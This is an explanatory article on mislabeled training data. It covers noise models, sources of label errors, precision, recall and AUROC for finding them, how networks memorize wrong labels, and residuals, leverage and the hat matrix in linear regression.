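# Finding mislabeled training examples by residual, leverage and influence

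## What label noise is and where it comes from

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a dataset. Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that people or programs have already labeled, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate, and nearly always some of the labels are wrong. Fitting a model to wrong labels causes extra errors. Checking every label by hand costs too much for most datasets, so researchers compute scores that let people check the most likely mistakes first. Many of these scores are based on three quantities from statistics. The residual is the gap between an example's recorded label and the model's prediction. Leverage measures how strongly an example's own label affects the model's prediction for that example; in linear regression, it depends only on how unusual the input is. Influence combines the two to estimate how the model would change if the example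 counted for slightly more or less.

In the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus, a collection of 92,189 emails for testing spam filters, a message to an alumni mailing list is wrongly labeled "spam". The mistake came to light when Graham-Cumming (2006, *SpamOrHam*) put the corpus on a website and asked visitors to sort the messages again, and several of them judged this one legitimate.

A spam filter represents each email as a list of *features*, numbers that describe the input, such as 1 if the word "alumni" occurs and 0 if not. The *label* is the recorded answer, here 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate. The *training set* is the collection of labeled examples the filter learns from, and the *test set* is a separate collection used to measure how well it does on new mail. The *model* is the formula that turns features into a *prediction*, such as the probability that an email is spam. A model that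 sorts inputs into classes is a *classifier*. A model's adjustable numbers are its *weights*, and a simple filter has one per word. The *loss* is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and training moves each weight a small step against its slope to reduce the loss.

In logistic regression, a standard classifier, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The slope for the weight of each word in the email is the prediction minus the label. If the filter gives the alumni email a 10% probability of spam, the right label, 0, produces a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and a slope of 0.1. The wrong label, 1, produces a loss of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 and a slope of −0.9. At a step size of 0.1, the right label would subtract 0.01 from the weight of every word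 in the email, including "alumni". The wrong label instead adds 0.09 to each weight, so the next email from the same list gets a higher spam score.

One such step rarely changes a decision, but many similar ones can. Graham-Cumming's example is US Airways marketing mail, which several of his visitors took for spam. If enough users report it, a filter may start quarantining the airline's mail for everyone who shares the system.

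### Mislabeled, ambiguous, or outside the classes

A mislabeled example is one whose recorded label differs from the label that a careful, informed annotator who knows the labeling rule would give. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reproduces the TREC organizers' rule, which counts an email as spam if it is unsolicited, unwanted and sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. Under this rule, a message to a mailing list that its readers joined is not spam, even if an irritated reader considers it spam.

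Other messages are ambiguous examples, meaning that informed annotators disagree about their labels. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007), in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, call newsletters, legitimate advertisements and similar messages gray mail. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited commercial mail from firms they have dealt with, while one-third consider it spam. They read 418 Hotmail messages closely and judged 163 to be gray. The label on a gray message reflects one user's preference, and changing it would only substitute another user's.

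An annotator who disagrees with the rest may have a good reason, so counting votes does not separate error from ambiguity. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked annotators to explain their labels. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open, and wrote an explanation for each label. A month or more later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation. Counting each label once per pair, 129 of 878 labels were errors by this test. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per pair, so much of the disagreement was legitimate. The pairs came from a pool selected for disagreement, however, so these proportions will not carry over to ordinary data.

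The count also depends on who judges the labels. One pair contains a newspaper price that might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the claim that the item can cost as much as $5. The annotator who had labeled this a contradiction withdrew the label on second reading, yet two of the other three accepted the explanation given for it. In total, 749 labels are kept when annotators judge their own, and 642 when a majority of their peers decides.

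Similar proportions appear in the data that developers use to fit language models to human preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that over 30% of the examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

Some examples have no right label, such as a photograph with a finger over the lens, and others have two. CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, includes pictures of a man holding a flatfish (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*). The official label is "flatfish", but workers who labeled them tended to choose "man".

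Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counted label errors in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their algorithm flagged 5,440 of 50,000 labels and suggested an alternative for each. Five workers reviewed each flagged image, and for 2,916 of the images, fewer than three workers agreed with the recorded label.

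| Verdict of the workers | Images |
|---|---|
| The suggested label is right | 1,428 |
| Both labels fit | 597 |
| Neither label fits | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

Only the 1,428 images in the top row, just under half, are clearly mislabeled and have a known correction. The 293 images are a mixture because workers chose between only two labels. Some may belong to a class the workers weren't offered, and others to no class at all.

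### Three noise models

A noise model gives the probability of each wrong label. Its general form is P(recorded label = j | true label = i, input = x), the probability that an example with true class i and features x is labeled j. Researchers use three versions, which differ in how much that probability can vary.

**Uniform flips**, or symmetric noise, hit every example with the same probability ε and spread evenly over the wrong classes, so with K classes each wrong one gets ε/(K − 1). With ten classes and ε = 18%, that is 2% apiece. For email, with two classes and ε = 10%:

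| True class | Recorded as legitimate | Recorded as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 90% | 10% |
| Spam | 10% | 90% |

**Class-dependent flips** vary with the true class and with nothing else. Cormack and Kołcz compared one website visitor's vote on each of 80,476 emails with the TREC organizers' more careful labels. Visitors marked 3,596 of 34,208 legitimate emails as spam, and 1,939 of 46,268 spam emails as legitimate:

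| True class | Recorded as legitimate | Recorded as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Spam | 4.2% | 95.8% |

**Instance-dependent flips** vary with the individual example as well. The figures in the next table are invented, and each row stands for a group of similar emails:

| Email | Share of its true class | Recorded as legitimate | Recorded as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: personal message | 75% | 96% | 4% |
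| Legitimate: airline offer to a customer | 25% | 70% | 30% |
| Spam: crude advertisement | 80% | 1% | 99% |
| Spam: fake message from a bank | 20% | 17% | 83% |

These figures average to exactly the rates in the class-dependent table above (0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 30% = 10.5% for legitimate mail). Any real dataset yields such a class-by-class table, but the table alone cannot show whether the errors are spread evenly within a class or concentrated in a few difficult kinds of example.

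Wei and colleagues tested whether labeling errors vary within a class. They paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as truck, deer and ship. Three workers labeled each image, and the resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10N. The researchers then divided each true class into five clusters of similar images and tabulated the flips, or changes from the true label to a wrong one, in each cluster. If flips depended only on the class, their probabilities would be nearly the same in all five clusters. This was true of artificial flips generated from the class-wide probabilities, but the workers' flips differed from cluster to cluster. The reported p-value, about 10⁻³⁶, overstates the certainty because the test measured the same labels ten times with slightly altered images, but the cluster tables also show clear differences. Kolcz and Cormack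 (2009) similarly found that labeling errors in spam data can depend substantially on a message's content.

Human labeling mistakes are harder to find than uniform random flips because people mislabel hard examples more often, and on those even the correct label would look doubtful. Uniform flips affect easy and hard examples at the same rate, and a wrong label on an easy example stands out.

### Sources of wrong labels

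Pure uniform noise is rare outside experiments. The closest everyday case is a slip of the hand. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) gives the example of a clerk who misclicks while entering a loan record. A crowd worker who answers at random to finish faster has the same effect.

Most crowd workers try to label correctly, and CIFAR-10N shows that their errors are instance-dependent. Workers on that dataset earned three cents for every ten images, plus a bonus if they labeled many. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote among three workers cut that to 9%. Workers also chose "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer" more often than the images warranted.

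Automatic labeling, by hand-written rules or by a language model, produces errors that repeat. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error from systematic error, such as when a language model consistently misclassifies certain topics. This systematic error is instance-dependent noise, and it is hard to spot because similar examples all carry the same wrong label, so none looks odd beside its neighbors. Some automatic errors are closer to the class-dependent model. In one biomedical dataset that *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) covers, most of the errors language models made when marking entity names were missed names, so labels flipped mainly from "entity" to "not an entity". On another dataset, the mix of errors changed with the wording of the prompt.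 Automatic labeling can also produce many errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), an automatic method for labeling false statements in model output was right on only 74.9% of one dataset.

Datasets scraped from the web take each image's label from the text that accompanies it. Wei and colleagues list estimated noise rates of 38% for Clothing1M (a million pictures of clothes in 14 classes) and 20% for Food-101N (310,000 pictures of dishes). Class-dependent flips describe part of this noise, since sellers and cooks confuse similar categories, but they don't describe errors caused by a misleading caption on a particular picture.

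Labeling errors in hard expert judgments fit the instance-dependent model most closely. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) favors this model for medical images because the chance of a wrong label varies with what the image shows. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the class can matter as well, because clinicians may assume diabetes too readily in overweight patients but seldom reverse a confirmed diagnosis. They consider this mechanism plausible but do not measure it.

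Labels can also be wrong because someone tampered with them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". These flips go in one direction, as in asymmetric class-dependent noise, but they presumably favor the attackers' own mail, which makes them instance-dependent too. They also fit poorly with all three models because a dataset with honest and hostile labelers has at least two labeling processes, while under the standard models, as *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) points out, a single process produces all the labels.

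Researchers also plant errors by changing some labels on purpose, so that they know which ones are wrong. They often use uniform or class-dependent flips because these let them control the exact amount of noise. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* uses both random flips and a more realistic method, which replaces final labels with those of annotators who had disagreed.

### Noise rate, precision, recall and AUROC

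The *noise rate* is the share of labels that are wrong. For the website votes on the TREC emails, it is (3,596 + 1,939) / 80,476 = 6.9%.

*Precision* is the share of checked examples that turn out to be mislabeled. For the flagged ImageNet images, it is 2,916 / 5,440 = 54% if every label that the workers failed to confirm counts as wrong, and 1,428 / 5,440 = 26% if only the clear corrections count. Checking examples at random gives a precision equal to the noise rate, on average, so a useful score must have higher precision than that.

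*Recall* is the share of all mislabeled examples that the check has found. If a dataset holds 500 wrong labels and a check of 400 examples finds 300 of them, recall is 300 / 500 = 60%, while precision is 300 / 400 = 75%. Calculating recall requires knowing the total number of wrong labels, which is the main reason to plant errors. Northcutt and colleagues had workers check only the examples an algorithm had flagged, so their average noise rate of 3.3% across ten well-known test sets leaves out the errors it missed and is a lower bound. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares methods by checking exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels. Precision and recall are then equal, since both divide the number of errors found by the same total.

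*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a whole ranking separates mislabeled examples from correct ones, without requiring a choice of how many examples to check. It is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, gives the same explanation for a filter that ranks spam above legitimate mail. Suppose two mislabeled examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mislabeled example scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

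Even when a score has a high AUROC, most of the labels it flags can be correct, because AUROC doesn't depend on the noise rate. Suppose a score flags 90% of the mislabeled examples and 10% of the correctly labeled ones in a dataset of 10,000. At a noise rate of 20%, it flags 1,800 wrong labels and 800 right ones, a precision of 69%. At a noise rate of 1%, it flags 90 wrong labels and 990 right ones, a precision of 8%.

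All of these measures assess only how accurately wrong labels are identified. Someone with limited time to check labels also needs to know whether a label matters to the model. The alumni email's label is wrong, but it would hardly change the filter among thousands of correctly labeled messages from the same list. A correct label on the only Finnish email in the training set, however, could determine how the filter treats all Finnish mail.

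## How wrong labels become model errors

Wrong labels cause model errors in two ways. They change the mix of labels among similar examples, so the model learns a shifted pattern. A flexible model can also memorize individual wrong labels, fitting each one only because that example was in the training set, and repeat the mistake on similar inputs. Stopping training early can prevent most memorization, but it cannot correct a shifted pattern. This difference explains much of why some experiments find little harm at 40% label noise and others find clear harm at 7%.

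### Noise that shifts the pattern

Take all emails with the same features, and let q be the share of them that are truly spam (label 1). Let a be the probability that a spam email's label flips to 0, and b the probability that a legitimate email's label flips to 1. An email recorded as spam is either real spam whose label survived, which has probability (1 − a)q, or legitimate mail whose label flipped, which has probability b(1 − q). The noisy probability of label 1 is the sum:

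(1 − a)q + b(1 − q) = b + (1 − a − b)q

The average logistic loss over these emails is lowest when the prediction equals the share recorded as spam. With unlimited data, a model that can fit this share for every kind of email therefore learns the noisy probability instead of q.

Suppose the filter quarantines an email when its prediction exceeds 0.5. If a + b is below 1, the noisy probability exceeds 0.5 when q is above (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b), which is the decision boundary.

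If both flip rates equal e, and e is below one half, the boundary is (0.5 − e)/(1 − 2e) = 0.5, the same as with clean labels. Only the model's confidence shrinks, because each prediction's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With unequal rates a = 0.4 and b = 0, the noisy probability is 0.6q and the boundary moves to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

| True share of spam, q | Prediction if a = b = 0.2 | Prediction if a = 0.4, b = 0 |
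|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

In the third row, the one-way noise makes the filter deliver a kind of email that is spam four times out of five. How many errors this noise adds depends on how much mail has a q between 0.5 and 0.83. If the features identify spam almost with certainty, q is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every email, and even one-way noise adds few errors.

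Equal flip rates also make learning harder, because they move noisy probabilities closer to 0.5, and a smaller distance from 0.5 is harder to detect in a limited sample. Near the boundary, the number of examples needed to tell which side an email belongs on grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many as with clean labels at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, every email has a noisy probability of 0.5, so the labels carry no information.

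Class-dependent flips at realistic rates may hardly move the boundary. For the website votes on the TREC emails, a is 4.2% and b is 10.5%, which moves the boundary from q = 0.5 to q = 0.46. Such flips also preserve the ranking of emails, because the noisy probability rises with q. A developer who knows the rates can therefore undo the shift by changing the threshold. In the example with a = 0.4, the new threshold is 0.3.

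Instance-dependent flips come with no such guarantee. If users report 30% of an airline's legitimate offers as spam, the filter learns a probability of 0.3 and still delivers them. If they report 60%, it learns to quarantine the offers, and more data collected in the same way only reinforces the error. It also rates the offers as more likely to be spam than any real spam that users report less than 60% of the time.

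With more than two classes, the true label has to remain more common than each wrong one. If labels flip uniformly among K classes, this holds for noise rates below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. If all the mislabeled examples in a class get the same wrong label, the limit is 50%.

### Memorizing individual labels

These calculations assume that the model gives similar emails the same prediction. A more flexible model can tell them apart and fit each label separately. A nearest-neighbor classifier is the clearest example, because it copies the label of the most similar training example. Suppose a group of emails is entirely legitimate, and 20% of their labels flip at random. A model that learns the noisy probability predicts a 0.2 chance of spam and makes no mistakes on new emails of this kind. A nearest-neighbor classifier copies a wrong label one time in five, however large the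 training set is.

Neural networks, which pass an input through several layers of weights, can also memorize labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by replacing the labels of standard image datasets with random ones. On CIFAR-10, a network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training labels whether they were true or random. Its test accuracy was 86% after training on the true labels and 9.8% after training on the random ones, about the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

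*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network limited to simple rules would fail to fit random labels, so its training error would be high. Actual networks can fit random labels, so high training accuracy does not show that the labels are right.

Zhang and colleagues also randomized only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Those errors were measured at the end of training, after memorization, so they do not measure how well the networks did earlier in training.

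### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that networks learn simple shared patterns before they memorize. In one experiment, they trained a network from 100 random starting points, each time for a single pass through the training data. With real data, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong, which suggests that the easy ones fit a common pattern. With random labels or random inputs, examples differed much less in difficulty.

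An example shows why the model learns shared patterns first. Take 100 nearly identical legitimate emails, 20 of them wrongly labeled spam, and let p be the filter's prediction for all of them. Each email contributes a slope of p minus its label, so the total is 80p − 20(1 − p) = 100p − 20. At p = 0.5 the total is 30, and training lowers the prediction for the whole group, including the mislabeled emails. At p = 0.2, the noisy probability, the total is zero. From then on, the model can reduce its loss only by memorizing, which means using details that separate the 20 mislabeled emails from the other 80, such as a rare word in one message.

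Real networks are harder to analyze, but *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a similar result for deep linear networks, whose layers only add and multiply. When trained on squared error, these networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first and fit noise late.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured the timing in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They used MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their network was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, with two hidden layers of 512 units each and about 670,000 weights. They changed a fixed share of each digit's labels to random wrong digits and trained for 200 epochs, with ten runs at each noise rate. The table gives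 averages over those runs, with test accuracy measured against correct labels.

| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels are memorized | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 23 | 20.0% |

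With 40% label noise, the network predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabeled training images at epoch 5, but by epoch 200 it reproduced the wrong label for 98% of them. Final test accuracy was close to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% at the four noise rates, which is what a nearest-neighbor classifier would get by copying the label of a random training example of the right digit.

The best accuracies show that uniform noise does little to shift the pattern of labels. Even at 80% noise, an image keeps its true label 20% of the time, while each wrong digit appears 9% of the time. When Baygorrea and Gomes made every label wrong, the network learned to avoid the true digit, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

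They also checked that the network had memorized particular errors rather than learned a rule for producing them. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the predictions reveal about the noisy labels once the true digit is known. The score reached 0.86 to 0.94 on the training images, but was at most about 0.03 on unseen test images with fresh noisy labels.

In another experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit, such as 3 to 4. After one epoch, the network gave the wrong label to 21% of the mislabeled images. The figure would be 19% if the network could not yet tell mislabeled images from correct ones, so nearly all of this early error came from a confused pattern. Each digit's images have only two labels, 60% true and 40% wrong, so the true label has a much smaller lead than under uniform flips.

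Stopping early avoided most of the damage from uniform noise. Test accuracy was 12 to 66 percentage points lower after training to the end than at the best epoch. Stopping can be timed with 1,000 held-out images that have equally noisy labels. The epoch with the highest accuracy on those images was within 0.3 to 0.4 points of the best test accuracy at noise rates up to 60%, and 2 points below it at 80%. Some methods for detecting wrong labels use the same early period. The study covers one small architecture, two simple image datasets and artificial noise, so the exact epochs will not carry over to other models.

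Memorization may also harm other predictions more in some networks than in others. On MNIST, Arpit and colleagues found that larger networks did better when part of the data was noise. They suggest that spare capacity lets a network fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the rest. But they found no relationship between network size and accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

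### How much harm the noise does

The Fault Lines benchmark provides the broadest evidence for tabular data such as loan applications and medical surveys. Jackson and colleagues tested 22 classifiers on 15 two-class datasets of 2,220 to 4 million rows. When labels were flipped at random, the strongest models lost little accuracy. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell from 85.1% with the original labels to an average of 83.6% at 30% and 40% noise. A support vector machine, a simpler classifier that separates the classes with a single boundary, fell from 83.4% to 78.1%.

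Jackson and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in performance with up to 40% label noise, but their test had little power to detect one because accuracy varies so much among the 15 datasets. CatBoost's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell from 84.0% to 78.8%. Uniform label flips would preserve this ranking with unlimited data, so the drop is probably due to limited data and some memorization.

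The results also depend on tuning. At 30% noise, a transformer neural network lost 0.8 points of accuracy with its best settings and 2.2 points on average across all the settings tried. CatBoost and the support vector machine tended to lose more accuracy on datasets with more columns.

The researchers then added "biased noise", flipping labels mostly in one direction within a chosen group, such as people in poverty or of a particular race. The flip rate within the group was 30%, which made about 7% of all labels wrong. This noise reduced the AUROC of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4% on average, about as much as 30–40% random noise did. On a dataset about hypertension, biased noise also reduced CatBoost's accuracy more than random noise at the same overall rate.

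The formula for the noisy probability shows how such noise affects groups differently. Suppose 30% of positive hypertension labels flip to negative among people in poverty, and no other labels change. The true probability needed for a positive prediction rises to 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for that group and stays at 0.5 for everyone else. A person in poverty with a 60% chance of hypertension then gets a predicted probability of 42% and a negative result, while a richer person with the same chance gets a positive result.

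Jackson and colleagues measured this kind of gap by comparing a classifier's true positive rates across groups. Biased noise widened the gap by 0.216 on average. On datasets about income and public health coverage, ResNet's fairness worsened substantially while its AUROC barely changed, so this damage may not show in an overall score. Random noise can also affect fairness. On a dataset about colleges, 30% random noise nearly doubled one measure of unequal error rates for a support vector machine, from 0.065 to 0.124.

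*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* presents LNMBench, which compares ten training methods designed for noisy labels with ordinary training on seven medical datasets. It reports accuracy at the best epoch and averaged over the last five epochs, which helps distinguish learning a shifted pattern from memorizing labels. The next table shows results for ordinary training on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes. The researchers created the instance-dependent noise by using another classifier's predictions to choose wrong labels that were plausible for each image.

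| Noise | Best epoch | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| Uniform, 50% | 93.8% | 52.3% |
| Uniform, 90% | 13.4% | 10.2% |
| Instance-dependent, 20% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Instance-dependent, 50% | 76.6% | 56.5% |
| Instance-dependent, 90% | 20.8% | 15.1% |

At 50% uniform noise, the network learned the task almost as well as at 20%, then lost over 40 points of accuracy as training continued. Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels brought accuracy back to 93.0%. At 50% instance-dependent noise, even the best epoch reached only 76.6%. Under this kind of noise, an image's wrong labels tend to fall in one or two plausible classes, which can become as common as the true class, so stopping early cannot restore the right pattern. The collapse at 90% uniform noise also fits the formula. By the benchmark's definition, an image keeps its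 true label 10% of the time and gets each of the eight wrong labels 11.25% of the time.

Three of the medical datasets contain real labeling errors. In one of them, DRTiD, community health workers labeled photographs of the retina, and an expert consensus serves as the reference. Ordinary training reached 61.5% accuracy at its best epoch and 46.4% over the last five. These figures don't show how much the label noise reduced accuracy, because the benchmark includes no network trained on the expert labels.

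Methods built for artificial noise can fail on real data. Ordinary training scored 49.7%, averaged over the last epochs on the three datasets, and only two of the ten special methods beat it. DivideMix, which came second under uniform noise, came last with 38.8%. One likely reason is that several methods treat examples with a high loss as mislabeled, but correct examples of rare classes often have a high loss too. On a set of skin images with 20% instance-dependent noise, the method Co-teaching discarded every correct example of two classes early in training and then never recognized either class.

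### Why some noise does less harm

*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the earlier poor results of Zhang and colleagues with a 2017 finding by Rolnick and colleagues that networks can withstand massive label noise if its distribution is slightly different. The two findings are compatible if the true label remains the most common one, there are enough correct examples, and the network does not memorize the mislabeled ones.

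Jiang and colleagues also compared uniform flips with label errors from the web. They collected images by searching for class names and had three to five workers judge whether each label was right. They used two datasets, Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. In each, they replaced 0% to 80% of the images with mislabeled web images. For comparison, they flipped labels uniformly at the same rates. The table shows the best accuracy during training, averaged over ten noise levels.

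| Dataset and training | Uniform flips | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained network | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained network | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Web errors did less harm in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet, which had already been trained on the same classes in ImageNet with mostly correct labels.

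Accuracy fell sharply after its peak under heavy uniform noise, but much less under web noise, and on Stanford Cars with web noise it hardly fell at all. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn patterns first when the noise comes from the web. Another explanation is that networks memorize the web errors late, as usual, but this does little harm. The fall in accuracy measures only harm, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

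Noise from web images is mild partly because the mislabeled images resemble the correct ones more closely than randomly mislabeled images do, and partly because many of them belong to none of the dataset's classes. Mini-ImageNet's "ladybug" class, for example, gained pictures of flies. If the test set contains no flies, a network that calls flies ladybugs loses no test accuracy from that mistake. Networks should therefore tolerate web noise when most of the errors are images from outside the dataset's classes. The instance-dependent flips in LNMBench are more harmful because they put plausible wrong labels on the kinds of image that the network must later classify.

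## Residual, leverage and Cook's distance in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of features. A mislabeled example has the wrong number, such as a price with a missing digit. In linear regression, residual, leverage and influence have exact formulas that are short enough to check by hand. For most other models, researchers have to approximate at least some of these quantities.

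Suppose there are n training examples and p weights, or parameters. The residual of an example is e = y − ŷ, where y is the recorded label and ŷ ("y-hat") is the model's prediction. Least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

Statisticians worked out most of the methods below in the 1970s. Analysts then mainly looked for odd examples by plotting residuals. Some statisticians recommended also looking at the variance of each residual, but this gave analysts two numbers per example and no rule for combining them. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed a single measure, now known as Cook's distance. In *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, Hoaglin and Welsch (1978) explained how to use leverage together with residuals. They credit the name "hat matrix" to John Tukey, who had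 shown them the technique about ten years earlier. Cook and Weisberg (1982) wrote a book on the subject, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

### The hat matrix and leverage

In linear regression, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. A straight line with an intercept shows this most easily. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the inputs and the labels, and let S be the sum of (x − x̄)² over all examples. The least-squares line passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), and its slope is the sum of (xⱼ − x̄)yⱼ over all examples j, divided by S. The prediction for example i is therefore

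ŷᵢ = ȳ + (xᵢ − x̄) × slope = Σⱼ hᵢⱼyⱼ, with hᵢⱼ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)/S

The weights hᵢⱼ form an n × n matrix, H, called the *hat matrix* because it turns y into ŷ. For any number of features, H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X has one row per example and one column per parameter. The labels do not appear in this formula, so the same features give the same hat matrix whatever the labels are (Carnegie Mellon University, *Outliers and Influential Points*, lecture notes, 2015).

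An example's *leverage*, h, is its own entry on the diagonal of the hat matrix. If its label rises by 1, its prediction rises by h. For a straight line,

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S

so leverage grows with the squared distance of the input from the average.

Leverage always lies between 0 and 1. To see why, fit a line to points that already lie on a line. The result is the same line, so applying H twice has the same effect as applying it once. H is also symmetric, and together these two facts give

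hᵢᵢ = hᵢᵢ² + the sum of hᵢⱼ² over all other examples j

Each example's leverage lies between 0 and 1 because it is at least as large as its own square. The leverages add up to p because H projects the n labels onto a p-dimensional space, so the average leverage is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying attention to any example whose leverage is more than twice the average.

With several features, an example can have high leverage even if none of its feature values is unusual on its own. Hoaglin and Welsch discuss ten wooden beams whose strength a model predicts from their density and moisture content. The lighter beams are mostly wetter, but beam 4 is both light and dry. Neither value is the lowest in the set, yet the beam's leverage, about 0.60, is the highest of the ten and just above the threshold of 2 × 3/10.

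At the upper limit, h = 1, the prediction equals the label whatever the label is. This happens whenever a feature is nonzero for only one example. If a spam filter used linear regression with one weight per word, and a word occurred in only one email, the fit would set that word's weight to make the email's residual exactly zero. A wrong label on this email would not change any residual.

### How leverage hides an error

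Suppose a typing mistake changes one label by an amount D. The prediction for that example moves by hD, and the residual is the label minus the prediction, so the residual changes by only

D − hD = (1 − h)D

The residual contains 80% of the label error when the point's leverage is 0.2, but only 8% when it is 0.92, because the fitted line has then moved most of the way to the wrong label.

An error of D in the label of example i moves the fitted line, which changes the residual of every other example j by −hⱼᵢD. If all the other labels lie exactly on a line, the squared residuals of all n examples add up to (1 − h)D², where h is the leverage of example i. The mislabeled example contributes (1 − h)²D² of this total, a share of 1 − h. At a leverage of 0.92, correctly labeled examples therefore account for 92% of the total squared residual. Someone who checks the largest residuals first may be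 checking correct labels whose residuals are large because of the mislabeled example.

### Held-out and studentized residuals

One remedy is to use the *held-out residual*, the gap between an example's recorded label and the prediction of a model trained on all the other examples. A short argument shows that one fit is enough to compute this residual for all n examples, so n separate fits are unnecessary.

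Take the line fitted without example i, and suppose that the label of example i happened to lie exactly on it. Adding the example would then leave the line where it was, since a point on the line adds nothing to the sum of squares, and the residual would be zero. The recorded label differs from this hypothetical one by the held-out residual. A label change of any size leaves a fraction 1 − h of itself in the ordinary residual, so e is 1 − h times the held-out residual, and

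held-out residual = e/(1 − h)

The division restores an error to its full size if the other labels are right. It also magnifies ordinary noise, such as measurement error in a correct label. Suppose the noise in each label is independent and has standard deviation σ. The residual of example i contains 1 − h of its own noise and a share hᵢⱼ of the noise in each other label, so its variance is

σ²[(1 − h)² + the sum of hᵢⱼ² over the other examples] = σ²[(1 − h)² + h − h²] = σ²(1 − h)

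The ordinary residual has standard deviation σ√(1 − h), and the held-out residual has standard deviation σ/√(1 − h). At a leverage of 0.92, the held-out residual's standard deviation is 3.5σ, so a value that would be unusually large near the middle of the data can be typical at the edge.

A *studentized residual* corrects for this by dividing the residual by its estimated standard deviation. The simplest version is e/(s√(1 − h)), where s² is the residual variance, meaning the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − p. Its weakness is that a large error also inflates s. The *externally studentized residual* avoids this by estimating the noise without the example in question:

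t = e/(s₍ᵢ₎√(1 − h)), with (n − p − 1)s₍ᵢ₎² = (n − p)s² − e²/(1 − h)

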